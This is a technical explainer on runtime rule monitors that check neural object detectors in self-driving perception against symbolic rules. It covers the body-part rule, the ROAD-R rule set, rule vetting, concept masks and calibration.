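# Checking object detectors against symbolic rules at runtime in safety-critical vision systems

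## What a rule monitor checks

An object detector is a neural network trained to list the objects in a camera image. Each entry has a box around the object, a class such as "person" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles and mobile robots use these lists to decide when to brake and where to steer. A rule monitor is a small program that runs beside the detector and checks its outputs against common knowledge about the visible world, for instance that an arm belongs to a person. An output that conflicts with this knowledge suggests that the detector has made a mistake, and the monitor can then warn the rest of the system.

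### Two errors in one street

Suppose a car drives down a shopping street. A woman steps out from behind a parked truck, which still hides her head and torso, so the camera sees only one arm and one leg. Across the road, a long coat hangs on a stand outside a shop. The detector draws a box around the truck, labeled "truck" with a score of 0.95, and one around the coat, labeled "person" with a score of 0.7. It draws no box around the woman.

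The woman is a missed detection, a real object that the detector does not report. The coat is a false detection, a reported object that is absent or badly located. A false detection may make the car brake unnecessarily. A missed detection is usually more dangerous, because the software that plans the car's path works from the list, which has no entry for the woman. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes nearly the same case, in which a detector that otherwise seems to work reliably misses a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. The confidence score is of little use here, because each score belongs to a box and a missed object may have no box.

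*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists wrong classes and wrong sizes as detector errors, alongside missed objects and "ghost" objects. For a monitor meant to protect pedestrians, wrong classes and sizes mostly reduce to missed or ghost objects. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a car, for example, it has missed a person. Whether a box of the wrong size counts as an error depends on how closely the evaluator requires boxes to fit, and evaluators differ. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) counts a person as missed unless the detector's box and the correct box share at least half of the area they cover together. Yatbaz and colleagues, whose detector reads laser scans instead of camera images, accept any box of the right class whose centre is within 3 metres of the real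 object's centre on the ground. Error rates from different studies are therefore rarely directly comparable.

### Checking without the true answer

During development, engineers find these errors by using a script to compare the detector's boxes with the ground truth, which is the set of correct boxes that annotators draw by hand. No one draws these boxes while a car is on the road, and there are too many images to label them all later. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* that Tesla's fleet would see over 100 times as many images in a day as the largest image dataset of the time contained.

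A perception monitor has to check for errors indirectly, as Cheng and colleagues point out, because nothing on board a car can directly measure whether a pedestrian is there. A motor is easier to supervise, since a program can measure its speed and compare the reading with a limit. A perception monitor can compare the detector's output with another sensor, with general knowledge about the world or with the detector's earlier outputs, or it can examine how the network reached its decision. Rule monitors use general knowledge, and also earlier outputs when a rule spans several video frames.

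Kang and colleagues describe a check that counts the objects for which a laser scanner's detector has a box and the camera's detector has none. A disagreement means that at least one detector is wrong, but the check does not show which, and both may be wrong even when they agree. A conflict with a rule can also come from a real exception to the rule. An arm with no person around it may mean that the detector has missed someone, that the "arm" is a branch, or that it belongs to a mannequin in a shop window. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022), the central work on the method, cautions that conflicts with a rule do not always correspond to errors.

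Each rule states one thing that should hold if the detection is right, but an output can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Even together, the rules don't define correct detection. Nobody can write down in terms of pixels what makes something a pedestrian, which is why the network is trained on examples.

### From concept to alarm

A concept is something visible that people can name and a rule can mention, such as an arm, a wheel or a person. A predicate is a function that says how true a statement about a concept is at some place in the image. It returns a truth value, a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so that "this pixel shows an arm" might have the truth value 0.9. A rule links predicates. Schwalbe and colleagues write their main example, the body-part rule, as

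IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p)

where p is a pixel and the arrow reads "implies". IsBodyPart(p) is true if the pixel shows at least one of the parts on a fixed list; theirs had eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. IsPartOfAPerson(p) is true if the pixel lies in or close to a person whom the detector has reported. The rule fails in only one situation, a body part with no detected person around it. A pixel of bare asphalt satisfies it trivially.

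The body-part rule is used to find missed detections, such as the woman behind the truck. To find false detections, Schwalbe and colleagues reverse the rule, so that a detected person should show at least one body part. This person-has-parts rule applies to the coat, which has a person box with no visible limb inside it. Both rules usually hold, but they have exceptions. For example, a real pedestrian walking away from the camera in a long coat may show none of the five parts.

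An output breaches a rule when the rule's truth value for that output is low. The monitor computes an alarm score, 1 minus the truth value, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold the engineers chose.

The detector in the street scene has a class for persons but none for arms. Standard detectors have few classes, because each additional one requires more labelling, and they seldom include parts of objects. Schwalbe and colleagues obtain the missing concepts from the network's activations, the large arrays of intermediate numbers that its layers compute as they turn an image into boxes. Engineers train a small model, called a concept model, on these activations to predict where a concept appears.

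The concept models are attached post hoc, after the detector has been trained and without changing it, so it outputs exactly the same boxes with or without them. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) note in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that a monitor that doesn't change the network also keeps the network's certification intact and saves developers from retraining it. Engineers can also add a concept and a rule later, when they learn of a new kind of failure.

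The street scene illustrates the whole chain, with invented numbers. The camera delivers an image, and the detector produces boxes for the truck and the coat. The concept models use activations the detector has already computed to produce a map for each body part, and the arm map has a value of 0.9 at a pixel on the woman's forearm. The monitor also builds a person map from the detector's boxes, which has a value of 0 at that pixel because no person box covers it. A formula from fuzzy logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1, combines the two numbers into a truth value of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the body-part rule. The alarm score is 0.9. If the threshold is 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm at that pixel, and the planning software responds, perhaps by slowing the car.

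The monitor has to work quickly. Cheng and colleagues treat ten images a second as a realistic processing rate. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.4 metres between images, so each image that passes before the alarm leaves the car that much less distance in which to brake.

### Judging the alarms

Precision is the share of alarms that point to real errors. Recall is the share of real errors that raise an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the detector has made no error of the kind monitored. Precision and recall mean little without the base rate, which is the share of all cases that contain an error. In the test data of Yatbaz and colleagues, the detector missed at least one road user in the lane ahead in 918 of 6,019 frames, a base rate of about 15%. A monitor that raised an alarm on all 6,019 frames would be useless, but it would have a recall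 of 100% and a precision of 15%.

A monitor's precision also depends on the base rate of errors. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the frames without an error. If 150 frames in 1,000 contain an error, it raises 120 correct alarms and 85 false ones, a precision of 59%. If the detector improves until only 10 frames in 1,000 contain an error, the same monitor raises 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its precision drops to about 7%. The base rate also depends on whether errors are counted per image or per box, since they may be common per image and very rare per box.

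A rule monitor takes a detector's confidence scores as truth values, so its results depend on how well those scores are calibrated. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct. Neural networks are often badly calibrated. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, it named a digit with a score between 0.95 and 1. Schwalbe and colleagues point out that bad calibration undermines the use of scores as truth values, because a statement with a truth value of 0.8 may then be no more credible than one with 0.6.

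### Other kinds of monitor

Rule monitors are one of several kinds of safety monitor. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) sort monitors mainly by whether they get their information from the network's inputs, its activations, its outputs or an additional sensor. What a monitor can catch depends as much on what it compares that information with as on where the information comes from.

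| Monitor | What it compares | When it could flag the missed woman |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The network's confidence, or the spread of repeated predictions, with a limit | The network produces a weak, doubtful signal where she stands |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The image, or its activations, with the training data | The scene differs from what the network saw in training |
| Internal activations | Current activations with patterns from earlier failures | The activations resemble those of frames with known misses |
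| Separate model or sensor | The detector with a second source | The second source registers something that the detector does not |
| Rules | Outputs and concepts with prior knowledge | A concept model finds her arm or leg |

Ferreira and colleagues stress that a detector may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on an ordinary one, such as an image of a woman behind a truck. Several recent monitors therefore learn to predict the detector's actual failures. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor reduces activations from a few consecutive frames to simple statistics and uses them to estimate whether the detector has missed something. Zimmermann and colleagues train theirs to compare the detector's activations with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network.

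A rule monitor with concept models uses activations as well as outputs, so it does not fit neatly into one of the usual categories. It differs from other monitors in that a person wrote down the standard it checks against. An uncertainty monitor can show that a network is close to giving a different output, but not that two of its outputs contradict each other. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor gives one estimate for the whole frame and does not locate the missed object, whereas a breach of the body-part rule comes with a location in the image and a reason an engineer can read, such as an arm detected where no person was. However, the rule covers only what its writer thought of. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude from their survey that no single monitor covers all the risks, which supports using rules alongside other checks.

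### Where the idea came from

Programmers have long used assertions, lines of code that state what must be true at a given point and signal a fault if it is not. Kang and colleagues applied this practice to neural networks in 2020. Their model assertions are functions that read a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious a suspected error is. One flagged cars that flicker in and out of a video, and another flagged vehicles that overlap in unrealistic ways. Each assertion they tested took at most 60 lines of code, and between 88% and 100% of what each one flagged was a real error. Often the model's confidence in these errors was high, so an uncertainty monitor would have missed them.

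Researchers in formal methods, who state requirements in logic and check them mechanically, developed similar checks using temporal logics, which have operators such as "always" and "until". *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) used a logic whose formulas can refer to the objects in a video frame, their classes and their confidence scores. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues) proposed the same logic as a language for the properties a vision algorithm should have. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) moved the checks to runtime, in a driving simulator, and included the geometry of the boxes. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and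 colleagues (2022) offered a richer logic for checking recorded data and observed that some basic sanity checks need no ground truth.

These rules mostly concern what a detector, or a program that tracks its boxes over time, already outputs. They cannot refer to the woman's arm if the detector has no class for arms. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid made this possible in 2022 by combining logical rules with concept models. They claimed that their approach was the first to check such rules without modifying the network while also using concepts that are neither its inputs nor its outputs, and graded confidence scores instead of a plain yes or no. Kang and colleagues' assertions also left the model unmodified and could return graded scores, so the novelty is mainly in the added concepts and the combination.

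The evidence covered only two detectors, five body parts and one collection of photographs. A later University of Lübeck thesis proposal, *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, describes the approach as demonstrated only on a very small setup and leaves open how many of a detector's failures break a known rule. The proposal comes from an institute that lists Schwalbe among its staff.

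## Choosing rules and predicting which errors they expose

The number of detector failures a monitor can expose depends first on the rules its engineers choose. Safety engineers usually start from a hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can turn this objective into a simple check that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser registers. The same approach fails for emergency braking in a car. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish the two.

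To choose a rule, engineers can pick a dangerous error, such as a missed pedestrian, and ask what would still be visible in the image when it happens. Often a limb would be, so they write a rule that connects limbs with persons. The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street*, a post about adding rules to the perception of traffic scenes, also recommends choosing objects that are easy to describe and to extract from sensor data.

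### Five kinds of rule for a single image

Most rules for single images draw on one of five kinds of knowledge. In the formulas below, p is a pixel, a and b are boxes, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Kind | Example | What a breach suggests | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part and whole | IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p) | A missed person | A statue, a poster, a mannequin |
| Class hierarchy | Bus(b) → Vehicle(b) | A wrong class, or a missing general one | Class definitions that do not nest |
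| Mutual exclusion | ¬(Red(b) ∧ Green(b)) | At least one wrong label | Two traffic lights in one box |
| Spatial | Person(a) ∧ Bicycle(b) ∧ OnTopOf(a, b) → Cyclist(a) | A cyclist with the wrong class, or a false bicycle | A person standing behind a parked bicycle |
| Physical | RoadUser(b) → TouchesGround(b) | A false or badly placed box | A car on a transporter, or feet hidden behind a parked car |

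The spatial and physical examples formalise two sentences from Schwalbe and colleagues, that a person on top of a bike is usually a cyclist and that road users usually do not fly. Whenever a rule is broken, at least two statements conflict, and any of them may be wrong. If the detector reports a person on top of a bicycle but no cyclist, the class may be wrong, the bicycle may not exist, or one may be behind the other so that they only overlap in the image. A camera image is flat, so predicates such as OnTopOf are unreliable without depth measurements.

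Hierarchy rules apply only to detectors that output both the specific and the general class. Engineers can take candidate rules from existing collections of knowledge. *Integrating Knowledge and Reasoning in Image Understanding* (2019) describes one such collection, *ConceptNet*, a large network of statements such as "a reptile is an animal", each with a confidence score. Many of its statements, such as that reptiles are cold-blooded, are useless to a monitor because a camera cannot check them. Others conflict with the way a dataset defines its classes. In the street dataset ROAD, for example, police cars belong to the class "emergency vehicle", which excludes the class "car". The common-sense rule that a police car is a car would therefore fail on every correctly labelled police car in ROAD.

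### Why the direction matters

The body-part rule can expose missed persons, and the person-has-parts rule can expose false ones, because the detector's own output is on different sides of the arrow. A rule with that output after the arrow can expose an object the detector missed, while a rule with it before the arrow can expose one reported without support. For example, "a wheel belongs to a vehicle" can expose a missed car, and "a car has wheels" can expose a false one.

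The innocent explanations for a breach also depend on the rule's direction. For the body-part rule, they are things that look like limbs but aren't attached to a living person. When Schwalbe and colleagues inspected the most illogical outputs of one detector, it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. They also found cases where an obstacle split the view of a person into separate pieces and the detector drew too small a box. A limb outside such a box breaches the rule even though the detector has found the person, so the breach indicates a location error. For the person-has-parts rule, the innocent cases are people whose limbs are hidden, like those of the pedestrian in the long coat, or too small in the image for the concept models to find.

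If the detector correctly ignores a life-sized figure on an advertising poster, the figure's arms violate the body-part rule and cause a false alarm. If the detector wrongly reports the figure as a person, the arms satisfy both rules and the monitor raises no alarm.

### Rules that hold always, usually or only on paper

"A traffic light is not red and green at once" has practically no exceptions, provided that each box contains one light. If a detector breaks it, at least one of the two labels is wrong. Part-whole, spatial and physical rules usually have exceptions. The Lamarr Institute's post gives the rule

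StandsOnPedestrianPath ∧ StandsNearTrafficLights → IsPedestrian

and points out that an object on a crosswalk could also be a dog or an obstacle from a construction site. A breach of such a rule is evidence of an error, and its strength depends on how common the exceptions are. One way to express this is to give each rule a weight and allow truth values between 0 and 1, as *Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (2021), the research paper behind the post, does with a framework called probabilistic soft logic.

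Norms such as "pedestrians cross at crossings" describe what people ought to do. They can help to judge the behaviour of road users, but they are poor evidence about whether a detector is right. A detector that reports a person crossing elsewhere may be correct. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a street away from any designated crossing. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning with Requirements* that the car made no attempt to brake or avoid her. A monitor that treated the norm as a fact would flag a correct detection of this pedestrian as suspicious. If the car then discarded suspicious detections, it would ignore the people most at risk.

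### ROAD-R: 243 rules tested on street video

The most detailed test of written rules on street scenes comes from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). It uses the existing ROAD dataset, which has 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a vehicle in Oxford. Each box carries labels from a list of 41, made up of 10 kinds of agent (such as pedestrian, bus or traffic light), 19 actions (such as braking, crossing or showing red) and 12 locations (such as pavement or junction). *ROAD-R* adds 243 rules in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule concerns the labels of one box in one frame.

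Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together. Another 27 require one label to be accompanied by at least one from a list. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The last two require every box to have at least one agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Together, the rules permit about 5 million of some 2.2 trillion label combinations.

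The team wrote a first set of rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only those that the human labels satisfied throughout the dataset. They left out norms that would need a logic with additional operators, such as the one about crossings. They also dropped the rule that nothing moves towards the vehicle and away from it at once, because some incorrect labels violated it.

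Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained six versions of a video detector, which differed in how they combined information from successive frames. For each box, a version gives every label a score between 0 and 1 and predicts the labels that score above a cut-off, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 0.9. Breaches were rarest at 0.1, but even there more than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share was 99%. The 2023 paper reports a share of at least 89% at every cut-off. Most predictions broke about two rules. More accurate versions were not more consistent with the rules, and one broke more rules than a less accurate version.

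These percentages count every rule alike, so they don't separate contradictory labels from missing ones. As the cut-off rises, fewer labels pass it, which should make contradictions rarer, yet the share of inadmissible predictions rises. The likely reason is that more boxes have no agent or location left. At a cut-off of 1.0 no label passes, and every prediction breaks exactly the two rules that require an agent and a location. Many of the breaches at high cut-offs are therefore probably missing labels rather than contradictions. But all six versions also produced contradictions at a cut-off of 0.5, sometimes reporting a traffic light as both red and green. Giunchiglia and colleagues show one version that labelled a light red in one frame and both red and green in the next.

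A monitor that raised an alarm at any breach would be useless with these detectors. A frame in ROAD contains five agents on average, so if nine in ten boxes break a rule, almost every frame contains a breach. At ten frames a second, the alarm would sound almost constantly, for good detections as well as bad ones, so its precision would be close to the base rate of errors. Even rules that rarely give false alarms would give many in combination. If each of 243 rules gave a false alarm on one box in a thousand, independently of the others, more than one box in five would cause a false alarm. Engineers therefore have to select a few informative rules, judge each one separately and set a threshold for how severe a breach must be to raise an alarm.

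*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) also uses ROAD-R, but avoids the problem by looking only for new breaches. It selects frames that satisfy a few chosen rules and tests whether small disturbances of the image make the networks break those rules.

### What correcting the outputs gained

A rule excludes certain combinations of labels, so a program can also change a forbidden prediction into a permitted one. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested this on all six versions. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and reports fewer false ones. Before correction, the versions scored between 27.57 and 30.78.

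The first method changed as few labels as possible, which made every version worse by 0.16 to 0.40 points. The drop is understandable because the rules show that labels conflict but not which of them is wrong. If a light is labelled "red and green", deleting either colour takes one change, and nothing in the method favours the correct deletion. The second method weighted each label by how reliably the detector predicts it and by its score in the case at hand, so that the program was more likely to change the less trustworthy labels. This never reduced accuracy, but the gains ranged from nothing to 0.18 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team reported the best of nine cut-offs for each version.

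Nobody knows a method that finds the best correction quickly in every case. With 41 labels, however, a standard solver took at most about a millisecond.

Using the rules during training helped more. Adding a penalty for breaking them raised the best version's score from 30.78 to 31.78. Correcting its outputs as well added only 0.03 points, bringing it to 31.81, the highest score of the study. The penalty did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule, and only the correction guaranteed consistent outputs. A broken rule is a reason for a runtime monitor to distrust an output, but the result is a warning against repairing the output automatically, because making it consistent does little to make it correct.

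### Vetting a rule before using it

Before adding a rule to a monitor, engineers can test it on ground-truth labels, which contain no detector errors. Each breach is then a real-world exception to the rule, an error in the labels or a consequence of how the dataset defines its classes. Someone has to inspect the breaches to determine the cause of each.

Engineers' next step depends on their answer, as two related datasets show. ROAD-R dropped the rule about moving towards and away from the vehicle because of faulty labels. Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024), in *ROAD-Waymo*, kept it and corrected the labels. They adapted ROAD-R's rules to American streets, producing a set of 251, and sent every breach back to the annotators. Four rounds of correction removed all the breaches and changed 6,276 annotations of tracked objects. Correcting the labels takes more work than dropping the rule, but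 it avoids discarding a true rule because of careless labelling.

It is just as important to count how often the rule's condition, its "if" part, is true. A rule whose condition never occurs has no exceptions, but only because it was never tested. ROAD-R contains more than a dozen rules about emergency vehicles. Khan and colleagues state in one place that ROAD has no emergency vehicles and in another that their own dataset has 11 times as many as ROAD, so the true number is unclear. If it is zero, the labels satisfied all these rules trivially. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a method for testing networks against written requirements, uses the same if-then form. One of its requirements forbids a driving network to accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in the same lane, so only an image with such a vehicle can test it.

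The exception rate should therefore be a share of the cases where the condition is true. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labelled boxes, of which 400 show a person on top of a bicycle, and 20 of those people are not cyclists. The rule fails in 5% of the cases it applies to, but dividing by all boxes would give a misleadingly low 0.02%.

Engineers should also consider the sample size when they find no exceptions to a rule. If a rule has no exceptions in n independent cases, its true exception rate could still be about 3/n, because a rule with that rate would show no exceptions in n cases about 5% of the time. With 30 cases, the true rate could still be about 10%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. Frames from one video are not independent because they show the same objects repeatedly, so engineers should count separate objects instead of frames.

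Even a rule with many cases and no exceptions can be wrong about the world. One of ROAD-R's rules excludes a traffic light that is red and amber at once. British lights show this combination just before they turn green, and the videos come from Oxford. The rule passed, presumably because annotators gave each light a single colour. A monitor using it would penalise a detector for a correct output. Another rule that passed is "a cyclist cannot brake". It makes sense only because the dataset's description of braking mentions lit brake lights, which most bicycles lack. Yet the explanation of another rule in the same list includes cyclists among those who can brake. Someone who knows the roads and the label definitions has to read each rule, regardless of how many cases and exceptions it has in the data.

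Checking a rule against ground-truth labels gives only a lower limit on its false alarms. At runtime, the concept models and the detector add errors, so the rule also needs testing on their actual outputs.

### Rules learned from data and the bias in written ones

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, and the more specific rules take several rounds of revision, according to the Lamarr Institute. Giunchiglia and colleagues consider the effort of writing 243 rules negligible compared with that of labelling 22 videos. Still, a program can do part of the rule writing.

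The smallest step is to let people write the rules and have a program learn their weights. The Lamarr Institute's post describes this for pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic signals. The team wrote rules about what lies under or behind an object, how far it is from others and which colours it has, drawing partly on the official colours of German signs. They then adjusted the weights using labelled training images. First experiments on distorted images showed improved robustness. However, the team took the object outlines from ground truth, which a car on the road does not have.

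Inductive logic programming goes further and derives the rules themselves from labelled examples, searching for logical statements that fit the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes its use for traffic signs, where a program derives rules from features such as shape and colour. One such rule might be that a red octagon is a stop sign. In that work the rules form part of the training penalty, so the work doesn't show how well they would perform in a monitor.

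Rules learned from the detector's own training data can pick up the same accidental patterns as the detector. If nearly all pedestrians in the data stand on pavements, the detector and the rule may both treat a person on the road as unlikely, and the rule will not flag the detector's mistake. Vetting the rules on labels from the same source would not reveal this, so learned rules need testing on data from other places.

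Schwalbe and colleagues warn that a rule writer's assumptions about anatomy can bias the rule and lead to unfair safety guarantees. Their list of five body parts suits people whose limbs and faces are visible. For a person in a long robe, or a wheelchair user under a blanket, the concept models may detect none of these parts. The body-part rule then raises no alarm if the detector misses the person, and the person-has-parts rule marks a correct detection as doubtful if the detector finds them. An average over all pedestrians can hide both effects, so for each group that a rule might disadvantage, engineers should count the exceptions and the cases where the condition is never true.

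## Reading concepts that the detector does not report

A standard detector has no class for the arms or legs that the body-part rule needs, but a network that recognises people in many poses probably has activations that respond to limbs. Engineers can use a concept model to test for these activations and turn them into a map. Schwalbe and colleagues based their concept models on *Net2Vec*, a method that Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2018. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), describes the changes that made the method work for object detectors, high-resolution images and concepts as small as an eye.

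### One classifier for every location

A layer of the detector outputs a grid of locations, each of which corresponds to a patch of the image. Every location has one number per channel, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. Suppose a layer has 256 channels on a grid of 40 by 40 locations. A concept model for "arm" then consists of 256 weights w and one constant b. It multiplies the 256 activations z at a location by the weights, adds up the products and adds the constant:

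score = sigmoid(w · z + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The sigmoid maps any sum into the range from 0 to 1, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2.2 gives about 0.9. The model applies the same weights separately at each of the 1,600 locations, an operation called a 1 by 1 convolution. A program then enlarges the 40 by 40 map to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values. The result is the concept mask, whose value at each pixel serves as the truth value of "this pixel shows an arm".

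Engineers building such a model first choose which layer it will read. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, note that information about a concept usually builds up over several layers to an optimum. Early layers tend to be best for colours and textures, and later ones for more complex concepts, so one monitor may read several layers. In the 2022 study, the models for Mask R-CNN, the larger of the two detectors, read ankles, eyes and legs from one layer and arms and wrists from the next.

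Engineers then mark the concept in a set of images and run the detector on them to collect the activations. An optimiser adjusts the concept model's weights to reduce the difference between the predicted masks and the marked ones. This takes few images because every location in an image is a training example. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues say the typical concept model has 500 weights or fewer, while a single image supplies at least 256 locations.

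A larger model could probably draw better masks, but they would be weaker evidence that the detector itself represents the concept. The image contains everything needed to find an arm, so a powerful enough model could learn to recognise arms using activations from a detector that had barely processed the image. If a weighted sum of the activations is enough to find the arm, the detector must have already done most of the necessary processing. This matters less for a monitor than for research into networks, because good masks are the main requirement for a monitor, but the simple model also takes less computation to train and run.

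The detector stays unchanged because the optimiser adjusts only the concept model, which passes nothing back to the detector. In the example above, one concept takes 256 × 1,600, or about 410,000, multiplications per image, whereas detectors typically perform billions. Schwalbe and colleagues call the added computation negligible. The method requires access to the detector's activations, which the supplier of a closed detector may not grant.

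### Body parts drawn from skeletons

The photographs in MS COCO, a large public collection, are labelled with person boxes and keypoints, the marked positions of joints and facial features, but not with outlines of arms or legs. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore drew approximate masks from the keypoints. For an eye, wrist or ankle, they drew a filled circle at the keypoint. For an arm, they drew circles at the shoulder, elbow and wrist and connected them with lines, and for a leg they did the same with the hip, knee and ankle. They set the width of the circles and lines to 5% of the person's estimated height. They treated a keypoint as absent if annotators had marked it as hidden.

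The predicted masks were evaluated by set intersection over union (set IoU). This is the total number of pixels, across all test images, that are in both the predicted mask and the label, divided by the total number that are in either. A pixel counts as part of the predicted mask if its value exceeds a threshold, which is either the default of 0.5 or tuned on separate images.

| Concept | Mask R-CNN, default | Mask R-CNN, tuned | EfficientDet D1, default | EfficientDet D1, tuned |
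|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.436 | 0.296 | 0.340 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.326 | 0.246 | 0.310 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.330 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Ankle | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.059 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.069 | 0.150 |

These IoU values are low. If a mask and its label cover equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.25 means that 40% of the mask's pixels are right, and an IoU of 0.06 means about 11%. The masks that the monitor builds from the detectors' own person boxes reached an IoU of 0.81 for Mask R-CNN and 0.68 for EfficientDet D1. The less accurate detector also had the weaker concept masks for all five parts.

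Part of the shortfall comes from the labels and the coarse grid. On a person 200 pixels tall, an arm label is a band 10 pixels wide, however wide the sleeve is, and a wrist label is a disc of about 79 pixels. If each grid location covers 16 by 16 pixels, a concept model that marks all of the correct location for a wrist and nothing else still has an IoU of 0.31.

### What a weak mask does to a rule

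Many mask errors do not affect the body-part rule. Inside a confidently detected person, the rule holds whatever the mask shows, so an arm mask can spread across someone's chest without harm. The mask also does not have to cover a whole limb. A few high values on the forearm of the woman behind the truck are enough to breach the rule. IoU penalises both kinds of imprecision in full, so a mask with an IoU of only 0.25 can still be useful for checking the rule.

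If the mask has no high values on a person the detector missed, the rule is trivially true and the error goes unnoticed. High values where nobody is present cause false alarms. Schwalbe and colleagues also describe enlarged masks that spill over the edge of a correctly detected person, which breaks the rule along the outline. The rule's condition is true if any of the five parts is visible, so one good mask can make up for four weak ones, but a falsely high value in any mask can also raise an alarm.

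The effects are reversed for the person-has-parts rule, where missed limbs cause false alarms and falsely high mask values hide errors. If the arm mask has high values on the folds of the coat outside the shop, the false detection appears to have an arm, so the rule holds.

Two other figures would therefore be better measures of a mask's usefulness to a monitor than its IoU. One is the share of visible people on whom at least one part has a high value, and the other is the share of images without people in which such a value appears. The IoU values above do not measure the second, because Schwalbe and colleagues trained and tested each concept model only on images that contain its concept. A model that marks branches as arms on empty roads could have the same IoU as one that does not.

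### Calibrating the scores

The body-part rule combines a score from a concept model with a score from the detector. Suppose the arm mask is 0.7 at a pixel where the detector's person score is 0.6. Combining the two is only meaningful if they are on the same scale, so both models need to be well calibrated.

To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by score, for instance from 0.6 to 0.7. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of predictions that are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

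ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share true in bin b − average score in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the number of all predictions.

For small concepts, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the maximum calibration error (MCE) can differ greatly. Suppose a mask gives 9,900 of its 10,000 pixels a score of 0.01, and 1% of these show an arm, which is perfect calibration. It gives the other 100 pixels a score of 0.8, but only 30 of them show an arm. The gap in that bin is 0.5, so the MCE is 0.5, while the ECE is only 0.005 because the bin holds 1% of the pixels. Those 100 pixels are the ones that raise alarms, so a low ECE is weak evidence that a concept mask is fit for a monitor. The MCE is more informative, though a bin with very few pixels can inflate it by chance.

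A concept model's calibration depends largely on its loss, the quantity that training minimises. Schwalbe and colleagues compared three losses on Mask R-CNN. Plain cross-entropy penalises each pixel by the negative logarithm of the score given to the right answer, and the average penalty is smallest when the score equals the true frequency. Balanced cross-entropy gives the rare concept pixels more weight so that background pixels do not dominate the loss, but this inflates the concept scores. If 1% of pixels show an arm and the weights give arm and background equal influence, the score that minimises the loss for a pixel with a 1% chance of showing an arm is 0.5. Dice loss rewards overlap between mask and label and has no term that pulls scores towards the true frequency.

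Averaged over the five concepts, the MCE was 0.15 for plain cross-entropy, 0.62 for Dice and 0.88 for balanced cross-entropy. Despite its high MCE, Dice had an ECE of only 0.01 because of the background pixels. With tuned thresholds, plain cross-entropy also gave the best overlap with the labels, with an average IoU of about 0.30, compared with 0.27 for Dice and 0.12 for balanced cross-entropy. At the default threshold, Dice was slightly better, at 0.26 against 0.24. The study used plain cross-entropy for its monitors.

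Schwalbe and colleagues then tried to improve calibration with a Laplace approximation. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many slightly different sets would fit the labels almost as well. The Laplace approximation describes these alternatives by a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. It is narrow in directions where a small change would make the loss much worse and wide where a change would hardly matter. The prediction becomes an average over all these weights. A common shortcut for this average is

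score = sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

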